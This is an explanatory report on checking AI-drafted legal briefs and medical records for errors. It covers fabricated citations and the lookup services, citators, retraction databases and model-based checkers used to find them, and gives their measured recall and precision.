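# Auditing AI outputs in medicine and law: what each layer of checking can and cannot verify

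## What can be checked in an AI-written document

An output audit is a check of a single text that an AI system produced. For example, a lawyer might look up every case cited in an AI-drafted brief, or a physician might compare an AI-drafted discharge summary with the patient's chart. Programs can do some of this checking too. Each check, human or automated, is an oversight layer, and a document may go through several before or after someone acts on it.

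The need to check AI output became widely known in 2023, when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a civil case in a New York federal court, filed judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (plausible falsehoods in a model's output), 1,264 of them from 2026. In medicine, *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated evaluation in healthcare, lists invented laboratory values and citations among the known failures of the models that now help write clinical notes and answer patients.

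### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, estimating at each step which words are likely to come next. This basic procedure does not include looking anything up. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain mathematically why a language model can produce falsehoods even when its training text contains none. Sorting statements into valid and invalid ones is easier than writing valid ones, and they prove that a model's rate of false output after the first stage of training is at least roughly twice its error rate on the sorting task. Sorting is easy where a pattern recurs, so models get spelling and grammar right, but it is hard for facts that follow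 no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but developers select models by their scores on popular tests, and a model that guesses outscores one that abstains because most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

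The same account explains why machine-written text can be correct in form but wrong in substance. Form is what a reader can judge from the page and the rules for laying it out, such as grammar, headings and the pattern of a citation. Substance is what a reader can judge only by comparing the text with something else, such as a case database or a patient's chart. An American case citation has a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports and a page number. That pattern recurs constantly in training text, while the numbers for one obscure case may occur once. A fabricated citation, one to a source that does not exist, can therefore be flawless in form. Tidy references in a human draft were at least some sign that somebody had looked the cases up, but they are very little sign of that in a model's draft.

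Retrieval-augmented generation adds the missing lookup. A search component first picks documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input, usually linking to them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that this fails because the search may return a case from the wrong state or decade, and the model may still write something that the retrieved passage does not contain. They put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false information, or wrongly claimed that a source supported their answer, on 17% to 33% of the questions. The problem has persisted since 2024. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real web search results still fabricated 3% to 13%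 of the web addresses they cited.

Retrieval helps an auditor mainly by providing a named document to compare the answer with. The model may not have used that document to write the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment did not reflect genuine use of the cited document. This is mostly not a problem for an auditor, who can still check whether the document supports the sentence.

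### One text or the whole system

Percentages like these describe systems and don't show whether a particular brief is right. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in court, stresses that a generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a population. He contrasts it with the output of older software that sorts a fixed set of documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. Because the set is fixed, anyone who reads all of it can work out what share of the relevant documents the software found.

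An error rate cannot show that a particular document is correct, but it can help a lawyer decide how closely to check it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, relies on this when it allows a lawyer to review less if prior testing of the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Williams's conclusion that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document therefore seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with his own call for published error rates. His better complaint is that hardly any such testing exists for legal work.

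### Two invented documents

Two made-up documents are the examples from here on. The first is an appeal brief with 60 citations. The client sued the US Department of Veterans Affairs over his treatment in a veterans' hospital, lost, and filed his notice of appeal 45 days after the judgment. The second is a hospital discharge summary, a record written for the patient's family doctor of what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The patient is a 74-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner apixaban and spent six days in hospital with pneumonia. A language model drafted both documents, and each contains seven errors, one for each property a reader might want to verify.

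| Property | Error in the brief | Error in the discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | One citation lacks the year of the decision | The allergy field, which the hospital's template requires, is empty |
| Existence of the source | One case is fabricated | The summary mentions a chest CT scan that never took place |
| Exact quotation | A quotation has "must" where the opinion has "may" | Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, appears as 1.3; the laboratory reported 1.8 |
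| Support for the claim | The brief cites a real case for a hospital's duty to warn patients; the court in that case left the question open | "Cardiology advised stopping apixaban"; the cardiologist's note advises a two-day pause |
| Continued validity | A higher court has since overruled one of the cases on the very point at issue | The dose of a blood-pressure drug comes from the admission list; a physician halved it on day three |
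| Completeness | A binding decision against the client is missing | The radiologist's advice to rescan a spot on the lung is missing |
| Soundness of the judgement | The brief concedes that the appeal was late under a 30-day limit; the limit for this client was 60 days | The summary advises the patient to resume ibuprofen for her knee, despite the blood thinner and her weakened kidneys |

### What each property needs for comparison

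A reference standard is what the auditor compares the text with to decide whether it is right. The table is ordered roughly from the least human effort to the most. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) rank citation errors in a similar way in *HALLMARK*, a test of programs that check academic references, but warn that the order of difficulty can be different for a model.

The standard for format is a citation manual or the hospital's template, and a short program can apply most of it. Every other row of the table concerns substance.

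Checking whether a cited source or record exists requires a complete register to search. Commercial legal databases come close for American case law, free ones have gaps, and a hospital record should hold a report for every scan. Definitions of existence also differ in borderline cases. *CiteAudit* (2026), another test of reference checkers, counts a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, so on a strict reading a real paper cited with the wrong year fails. Kim and colleagues found that the treatment of such near misses changes which checker ranks best.

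A checker can verify an exact quotation by comparing it, character by character, with the full text of the source, and can verify the creatinine value against the laboratory's own report. Checking a pinpoint citation, which names the exact page that should support a claim, also requires official page numbers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study of legal citation errors, reports that for many cases only the commercial services carry those numbers.

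Matching characters is not enough to check whether a source supports a claim, because someone has to understand both. A citation to a real source that does not support the claim is a misrepresentation. The checker can compare the claim with the source but still has to judge the degree of support, and there are more than two possible verdicts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes seven, including partial support, where the source establishes something narrower than the claim, and a verdict for sources that are on topic but do not address the point.

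In medicine the source is often the patient's record, and clinicians know things that nobody wrote down. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that compares statements with the record. It often marked clinicians' own sentences as unsupported because the record lacked this information. For example, if a nurse learned at the bedside that a patient lives with her daughter but never entered it, a discharge summary that mentions it would fail the check even though the statement is true.

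Checking whether a source is still valid requires a reference that someone keeps up to date. In law this is a citator, a database service that shows whether later courts have overruled, limited or followed a case. Most citators require a subscription, and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, doesn't show whether a case is still good law. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, one of the tools they tested, answered a question with the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Casey*. The case is real and did set out that standard, but the Supreme Court had overruled it two years earlier. A lawyer with a citator may well find this check quicker than reading a case to see whether it supports a claim. The check comes later in the table because a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest standing, so the lawyer often has to do some reading anyway.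 In a patient's record, the latest entry normally prevails, but a change may not have been recorded.

Completeness is harder to check because a text does not show what it omits. Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. No list exists of every decision that a good lawyer would have cited in the brief. The discharge summary is easier to check because the patient's record is finite and contains everything the summary could have missed. A reader could in principle go through the record entry by entry, but would still have to judge which entries the family doctor needs. Completeness is also harder for software to check. In one experiment that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models, all now old, averaged 97.6% accuracy against clinicians' labels on whether a medical answer matched scientific consensus, and 68.2% on whether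 it left something out.

Often the only standard for sound judgement is the opinion of experts, who disagree with one another. But some errors of judgement can be settled definitively once somebody asks the right question. One example is the brief's concession about lateness, which is adapted from the main example in Taranukhin and Shwartz. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. The rule is real and in force, the brief could quote it exactly, and it supports the sentence "civil appeals are due in 30 days". But when a federal agency is a party, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days, so an appeal filed on day 45 was on time.

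Taranukhin and Shwartz write the relation that matters as W(c, a, k), where c is a claim, a is the authority offered for it, and k is the legal context, including the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Comparing the brief with its cited sources covers c and a. The fact that keeps the 30-day rule from applying is part of k, and a checker who has only the brief and the rule may never think to ask about it. The ibuprofen advice also fails because of context. The drug is on the patient's home medication list and her knee does hurt, but the advice is bad for someone with her kidneys, and the miscopied creatinine value hides this from a physician who reads only the summary.

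### Measuring a check

Checks make mistakes as well, in two directions: they pass errors and they flag correct items. Three ratios describe how often.

- Recall = errors flagged ÷ all errors
- False positive rate = correct items flagged ÷ all correct items
- Precision = errors flagged ÷ all items flagged

The base rate is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks them. Liu and colleagues measured it for case citations, counting those that did not exist or had the wrong case name. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1 of late 2025, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. The lowest error rate was 1.23%, for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and the rate for GPT-5.1 was 6.57%. The invented brief, with one fabricated case in 60, has a base rate of 1.7%.

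Recall and the false positive rate do not change with the base rate, so long as the errors are of the same kind. Precision does. False alarms come from the correct items, and when errors are rare the correct items are so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers the real errors. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Kim and colleagues supply realistic values for r and f. They gave language models references to computer-science papers, without access to any database, and asked which were hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7, in a run of September 2026, had a recall of 90.6% and a false positive rate of 15.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in May, flagged far less: 47.6% and 5.0%. The formula then gives these precisions:

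| Base rate | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (an evenly balanced test) | 85% | 90% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's legal citations) | 29% | 40% |
| 2% (Kim and colleagues' estimate for submitted papers) | 11% | 16% |
| 1.23% (the best GPT-4o release) | 7% | 11% |

These models were checking academic references, so the legal rows illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how the models would do on a legal brief. Error rates can also change under the same model name. Opus 4.7's false positive rate was 7.2% when Kim and colleagues ran the same test in May, less than half the September figure.

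The table is also a reason to read published precision figures with care. Researchers can compute recall only if they know where all the errors are, so they plant many errors in their test sets. Liu and colleagues built a test set in which 1,107 of 4,499 citations, about a quarter, contain an error, and they state that this proportion is not meant to match real filings. Precision measured on such a set will be too high for ordinary documents, where errors are rarer. Nobody knows how many errors a live brief contains, so the lawyer checking it cannot know the check's recall.

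Kim and colleagues treat the false positive rate as the main obstacle to using these checkers because they have in mind a conference that screens thousands of papers with few reviewers. False positives are less of a problem for a lawyer checking one brief. A checker with the September figures for Opus 4.7 would flag about ten of the 60 citations, nine of them wrongly, and looking up ten citations would take an afternoon at most. The checker would also pass the fabricated case about one time in ten. The case would then be listed as clean along with some fifty others, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, would make the lawyer less likely to look it up.

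## Looking up whether a source exists and is still valid

The models that Kim and colleagues tested had to rely on memory, which is much less reliable for court cases than checking a register. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen (2026) asked 21 models for case citations without letting them search. On tasks that required recalling the right authority, 20 of the 21 gave specific but wrong or largely wrong answers more than 94% of the time.

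### How a program looks up a case

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, opened a free citation lookup service in 2024. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a response to the lawyer whose ChatGPT-written brief had made international news. A user submits up to 64,000 characters of text, about fifty pages, and the service looks up the case citations in it. Free Law Project's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, describes the stages of this process, which a citation discussed by Liu and colleagues illustrates, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)".

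The program first extracts the part of the citation that locates the case, here 995 F.2d 348, which means volume 995 of the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, starting at page 348. The numbers after it are the pinpoint pages, and the brackets hold the court and the year. The program then rewrites the abbreviation in its standard form, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations remain ambiguous. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports.

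Next the program looks up the citation in an index of 18.1 million. It may find one case, or several if the abbreviation is ambiguous or two short decisions share a printed page. It may recognise the series but find no case at that page, or it may not recognise the series, as with "33 Umbrella 422", an example from the documentation.

The search uses the volume, series and page but ignores the case name, so a match shows only that some case starts on that page. A search for 995 F.2d 348, for example, finds *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, whatever case name the citation gives. Someone therefore has to compare the names, allowing for abbreviations. One filing in Liu and colleagues' material has "FOP Lodge No. 89" where CourtListener has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".

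A failed match may be a human slip rather than something a machine made up. Liu and colleagues' checking program found more than ten such slips in briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, such as 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659.

Free Law Project's service does not look up statutes, law journal articles or short back-references such as "id.", and it does not try to match a case citation that lacks a volume or page number. In one of the real filings used in Liu and colleagues' study, a man representing himself in a Nevada federal court cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". The service would not have flagged it because the citation has no volume or page number.

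### Fabrication rates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Lookups would matter less if models were inventing fewer and fewer cases. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 drafting tasks to test whether they were. They collected real filings that contained AI-generated citations and worked out what requests could have produced them. One task asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a litigant a waiver of court fees. They tested eight models, each the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked the resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription service.

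About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were wrong, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), so the large early improvement did not continue, at least in the free version. Paid models and legal research tools may do better or worse. These figures exclude misrepresentations, so the full error rate is higher.

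The newer models also put more citations into each document and chose less famous cases. The median number of citations from other decisions was above 500 for cases cited by the GPT-3.5 models and as low as 105 for those cited by GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder to check because a free database is more likely to lack them. Obscurity alone cannot explain the errors, though, since GPT-4o made the fewest.

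### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts whose errors are known, to measure how well programs can do the checking. Of these texts, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 are statements of what a particular case decided, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as correct.

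The five types of error are modelled on those judges have complained about in real filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup alone can detect only non-existent cases and mismatched names.

Most of the tests used an agent, a language model that works in steps, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. This agent could look up a citation, open an opinion, search its text or search the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and had to finish within 30 steps. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the model Opus 4.8 and access to CourtListener. The table gives results on the 390 texts reserved for testing, with recall for each of the five error types.

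| Error type | Example of a planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "133 S. Ct. 1017" became "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Case name mismatch | "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338" became "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | page 514 became page 511 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
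| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresentation | a statement about "these rules" became one about "any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| All types, recall | | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| All types, precision | | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| Average steps per excerpt | | 15.3 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Access to databases helped GPT-5 find errors much more than it helped the model avoid false alarms. Without tools, its recall was 58.2% and its precision 36.9%. Even with tools, about six in ten of its flags were wrong, and the test texts contained far more errors than a normal brief. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5's results would probably be more useful to a lawyer checking one brief, and Claude Code's to a court clerk checking hundreds of filings.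 The comparison doesn't show which model is the better checker, because Claude Code and the GPT-5 agent also differ in their instructions and tool use.

The number of steps limits what an agent can check. Half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations, yet GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them, and more than a third of the errors it missed were ones it had not reached. It wasted some steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which it did in 39.7% of excerpts, usually after a search that had found nothing useful. At GPT-5's average pace, the invented 60-citation brief would need a few hundred steps, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

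### When a real case is missing from the database

According to Free Law Project (2026), CourtListener has over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts, but its collection is incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from the briefs they gathered, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, had no entry in CourtListener. Most of these used numbers assigned by Westlaw or LexisNexis, such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may hold such a decision without listing its Westlaw number.

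If the invented brief is typical, a lookup will return "not found" for about six of its genuine citations. It may return the same result for the fabricated case, with nothing to distinguish that case from the six genuine ones.

The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude Code flagged 14. According to Liu and colleagues, the weaker models treated absence from CourtListener as proof of fabrication, while the stronger ones kept searching. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources and left 33 undecided. For example, it confirmed *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, by finding it quoted in a document from a 2014 federal lawsuit.

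A quotation in a document from 2014 is good evidence that the quoted source exists, because nobody was drafting with ChatGPT then. A quotation in a 2026 document would be weaker evidence. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that documented cases of hallucinated authority now include judges' own orders, so a fabricated case may already appear in an official document when a checker looks for it.

The benchmark cannot show how well any of these programs distinguishes a fabricated case from a real case missing from the database. To make each non-existent citation, the researchers invented a law report series, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and added random numbers. This guarantees that the case does not exist, but it makes the error easy to spot, since Free Law Project's service reports an unknown series differently from a missing case. The researchers also did not alter any citation that CourtListener lacked,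 so a program could score almost perfectly on existence by accepting any missing case from a real series. That rule would be dangerous in practice because a model that invents a case can easily give it a real series and a plausible page. The 100% recall for non-existent cases is best read as a result for crude fabrications.

A Westlaw subscription settles most of these doubts, though Liu and colleagues could not find a few of the old briefs' citations there and could not be sure that they didn't exist. The free database, CourtListener, also lacks some page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved from it, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which is a large part of why pinpoint errors were the hardest to catch. In one excerpt, GPT-5 had to check a quotation cited to pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. CourtListener's copy was the version the Supreme Court issued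 on the day of the decision, before the case had page numbers in a bound volume. The agent found the quoted words but could not tell what page they were on, so it searched the web for a copy with page numbers.

American court opinions are in the public domain, but reading them can be expensive. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite a law library's estimate that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 for a query. People without a lawyer are the least able to pay this. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, that covers all its jurisdictions and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In 2025 a Canadian tribunal could therefore write that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", an assumption an American judge cannot make. Liu and colleagues add that CanLII does not allow automated agents,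 so a person has to do the search.

People who pay for a database may still not use it to check sources. *Commit or Abstain?* recounts that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Medical references and the Lancet audit

A reference to a medical article usually includes an identifier that simplifies the lookup. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, gives each article a number, the PMID. Most journals also register a permanent identifier for each article, the DOI, with the organisation Crossref. A checker retrieves the record for the identifier and compares its title and authors with those in the reference.

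In medicine, failing to compare a reference with the paper its DOI leads to is as risky as ignoring the case name in law. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2024 and 2025 for papers on 25 ear, nose and throat guidelines, and checked all 1,947 references. The most accurate version, ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, got 51% right. On any one day, at most 26% of a version's references were wholly invented. Many of the others described a real paper but gave a wrong author or DOI. Often only the last digit of the DOI was wrong, but the altered DOI belonged to a different paper, so a program that checked only whether the DOI exists would have accepted the reference.

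The largest check of this kind on published medical papers, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The researchers took 2.5 million papers dated January 2023 to February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles. For each reference with a PMID (PubMed's ID number for a paper), they fetched the record under that number and measured how closely its text resembled the reference. They ran the poor matches through a series of filters to remove false alarms, then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as an error if the cited paper turned up under another number, and as a fabrication if it turned up nowhere.

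Of 97.1 million references, the researchers judged 4,046 to be fabricated, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two. The worst example was a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references the researchers could check were invented, each on the right narrow topic and credited to real urologists. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because clinical guideline writers rely on reviews.

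The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably false alarms. Topaz and colleagues did not measure its recall. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the limits, along with the restriction to freely available papers and the exclusion of references without a PMID, which made up 23% of the 125.6 million references in the papers. The exclusion probably matters most, because an invented paper has no PMID of its own. An invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a false PMID or one belonging to another paper. Many fabricated references probably have no PMID, in which case the audit never examined them.

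A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), searched for references by title, so it did not depend on identifiers. It checked 111 million references in papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central against two large indexes and then Google Scholar. References can fail such a search without being fabricated, for example when a program misreads the title, so the researchers used the failure rate from before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 alone contained 8,140 fabricated references, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years.

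Zhao and colleagues' figure depends on the assumption that nothing else raised the failure rate after 2022. The steep rise and its link to other signs of AI-assisted writing make that plausible. The method may even undercount, because the researchers accepted a work as real if several papers cited it, even when Google Scholar had no record of the title. An invented reference that authors copy from one another would therefore eventually pass. An estimate of the excess also doesn't identify which references in a manuscript are false. The Lancet method does, but it misses many. Editors and peer reviewers seem to catch few on their own. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references into journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

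### Citators

None of the five error types in LePhantomCite covers citing a source that is no longer valid, so a program with a perfect score on the benchmark could miss the overruled case in the invented brief.

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case exists and is still valid. The main American ones are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law (Demir and Canbaz, 2026, *Validate Your Authority*). Editors at these companies read later decisions that cite a case and label how each one treats it, and the service sums up the labels in a coloured flag. "Overruled" means that the later court rejected the rule. "Distinguished" means only that the court found the facts of its own case too different for the rule to apply, so many flagged cases are still safe to cite for the point at issue.

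Citators make mistakes and do not always agree. Demir and Canbaz cite two comparisons of the commercial services, by Taylor in 2000 and Hellyer in 2018, which found that the services missed or mislabelled a substantial portion of negative treatments. Some of the disagreement is harmless. Demir and Canbaz reused Hellyer's expert labels for 239 later decisions, and in 46 of them the experts would accept more than one label, such as "criticized" and "questioned". In 10 others, a citator had given a negative label to a decision that Hellyer considered neutral. A missing flag is more dangerous, but this collection cannot be used to measure how often that happens because every decision in it already had a flag.

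Demir and Canbaz then tested whether language models could do the editors' work. They gave four models from 2025 the paragraphs in which a later court discusses the cited case, and asked how the court had treated it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right one of five broad categories 79.1% of the time, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%. Gemini detected 21 of the 30 instances (70%) in which the later decision showed that the cited case was no longer valid.

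This was also an easy version of the job, since the researchers had already found the right paragraph. A real citator must find every later decision that matters. CourtListener could do part of this. Free Law Project's *Legal Citation APIs* give free access to millions of links between citing and cited decisions. The links do not show whether the later court approved of the earlier case, so someone would still have to read each decision, and any case missing from the database would be missed. However, a checker who misses the decision that overruled a case may still learn of it from another decision that mentions it. In Demir and Canbaz's collection, only six decisions are labeled "overruled", while 18 are labeled "overruling recognized by", which means that a court mentioned that another court had overruled the case.

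A model without a citator has only its training text, which may contain hundreds of approving citations written before a case was overruled. Retrieval does not necessarily help, as Magesh and colleagues' example of the abortion case *Casey* showed.

### Retracted articles and old guidelines

In medicine, the nearest equivalent to overruling is retraction, in which a journal withdraws an article because of serious error or misconduct. A retracted article keeps its title, DOI and PubMed record, so it will still pass an existence check. Checking for retraction is quick because PubMed marks the records of retracted articles, and Crossref provides free access to the Retraction Watch database, a list of retractions that can be searched by DOI.

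Models are poor at recognising retracted articles from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly said no for 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B for 88%. When a model did recognise a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. False alarms were very rare, at 55 among 34,070 sound articles. A claim from one of these models that an article has been retracted is therefore worth checking, but a claim that it has not been retracted is almost no evidence that the article is still valid. The test did not measure how often models cite retracted work when they write.

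Retraction databases can list only what journals have acted on. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. A doctor who looks up one of these papers will therefore usually find no notice of the problem. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform patient care.

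Clinical guidelines go out of date without anyone retracting them. The issuing organisation often publishes the next edition as a new paper with its own identifier, and the old edition remains a real publication that can be cited correctly. The two titles may be nearly identical. When Pastucha and colleagues chose their 25 guidelines, they had to remove repeats whose titles differed only by the added word "update". A program that matches titles loosely could confirm a reference to the old edition by finding the new one. The dependable check is to compare the date of the cited edition with that of the current one on the issuing organisation's website. If the dates differ, someone still has to read both editions to see whether the recommendation in question has changed.

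## Checking whether the source supports the claim

A program can look up a citation by matching names and numbers, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading the source. In the invented brief, the citation for a hospital's duty to warn patients passes every lookup, although the court in that case left open whether hospitals have that duty.

### How a program checks support

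Automated checkers usually split the text into claims, fetch the source, judge each claim against it and combine the verdicts. Choices made at each step affect the result.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program that checks medical answers against the web pages they cite. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into atomic claims. One answer included the statement that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain gene variant develop iron-overload disease. GPT-4 split this into two claims so that each figure could be checked separately, since a source may contain only one of them. A doctor compared 330 such claims with the original answers and found that all of them appeared there, but that GPT-4 had left out six others. SourceCheckup does not check omitted claims against the sources.

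The program then fetches the source, which may be a whole web page, one section of a guideline or a single page of a court opinion. A longer text is more likely to contain support for the claim, but it gives a person confirming the verdict more to read.

Next, an LLM judge (a language model used to grade text) checks the claim against the fetched text. SourceCheckup uses two verdicts, supported and not supported. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four: full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. In that study, only two of about 7,000 claims that came with a quotation contradicted the source, but partial support was common. A reader who looks only for contradictions will therefore miss most of the problems.

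In the last step, SourceCheckup compares every claim with every source the answer lists, and passes a claim if any one of them supports it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because models often list their links at the end of a paragraph without showing which link belongs to which sentence. The rule is too lenient for a legal brief, where citing the wrong case for a sentence is an error even if another case in the brief would have supported it.

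### Single claims and whole answers

A checker can report the share of claims that their sources support, or the share of answers in which every claim is supported. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4 with web search, sources supported 69.4% of claims, and 54.3% of answers were fully supported.

If each claim independently had the same probability p of being supported, an answer with n claims would be fully supported with probability pⁿ. GPT-4's answers contained 6.18 claims on average, and 69.4% of them were supported, so only about 10% of answers would be fully supported. The actual figure was five times as high because unsupported claims were clustered in certain answers. More than a fifth of GPT-4's answers listed no source, which left every claim in them unsupported. The type of question also mattered, with about 80% of answers fully supported when the question came from a Mayo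 Clinic page and about 30% when it came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions.

Longer answers also score lower when every claim in an answer must pass. *Med-V1* (2026), a study of small models that check biomedical citations, counted 5.1 to 7.4 claims per answer from GPT-4o and 18.6 to 36.3 from GPT-5, depending on the citation style requested. If 95% of claims are supported and errors are independent, about 74% of answers with six claims will pass, but only 28% of answers with 25 claims will. A newer model can therefore look worse than an older one just because it writes more. The whole-answer score is still the relevant one for a patient who will act on everything in the answer, but an auditor needs a verdict on each claim to know where to look for errors.

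### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured how well language models do the judging step in law. The material was about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and several hundred from Supreme Court briefs. All of them offered a case as direct support for a legal rule. Verma treated the original citations as correct and made wrong ones at three levels of difficulty:

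- **Easy:** a citation from an unrelated document replaced the original.
- **Medium:** the replacement was another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The collection of briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs, so this level covers opinions only.
- **Hard:** the case stayed the same and only the page changed, for example from 105 to 112.

Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole opinion if the citation named no page. The models did not have to find the page themselves, which had been a common obstacle for the agents in Liu and colleagues' study. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

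Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in fourteen configurations. GPT-5.4 ran twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to high, so that the model worked through the problem in writing before answering. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors at the easy level and 74% to 93% at the medium level. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives recall and false positive rates for seven of the configurations.

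| Model | Medium, opinions | Wrong page, opinions | False positives, opinions | Wrong page, briefs | False positives, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
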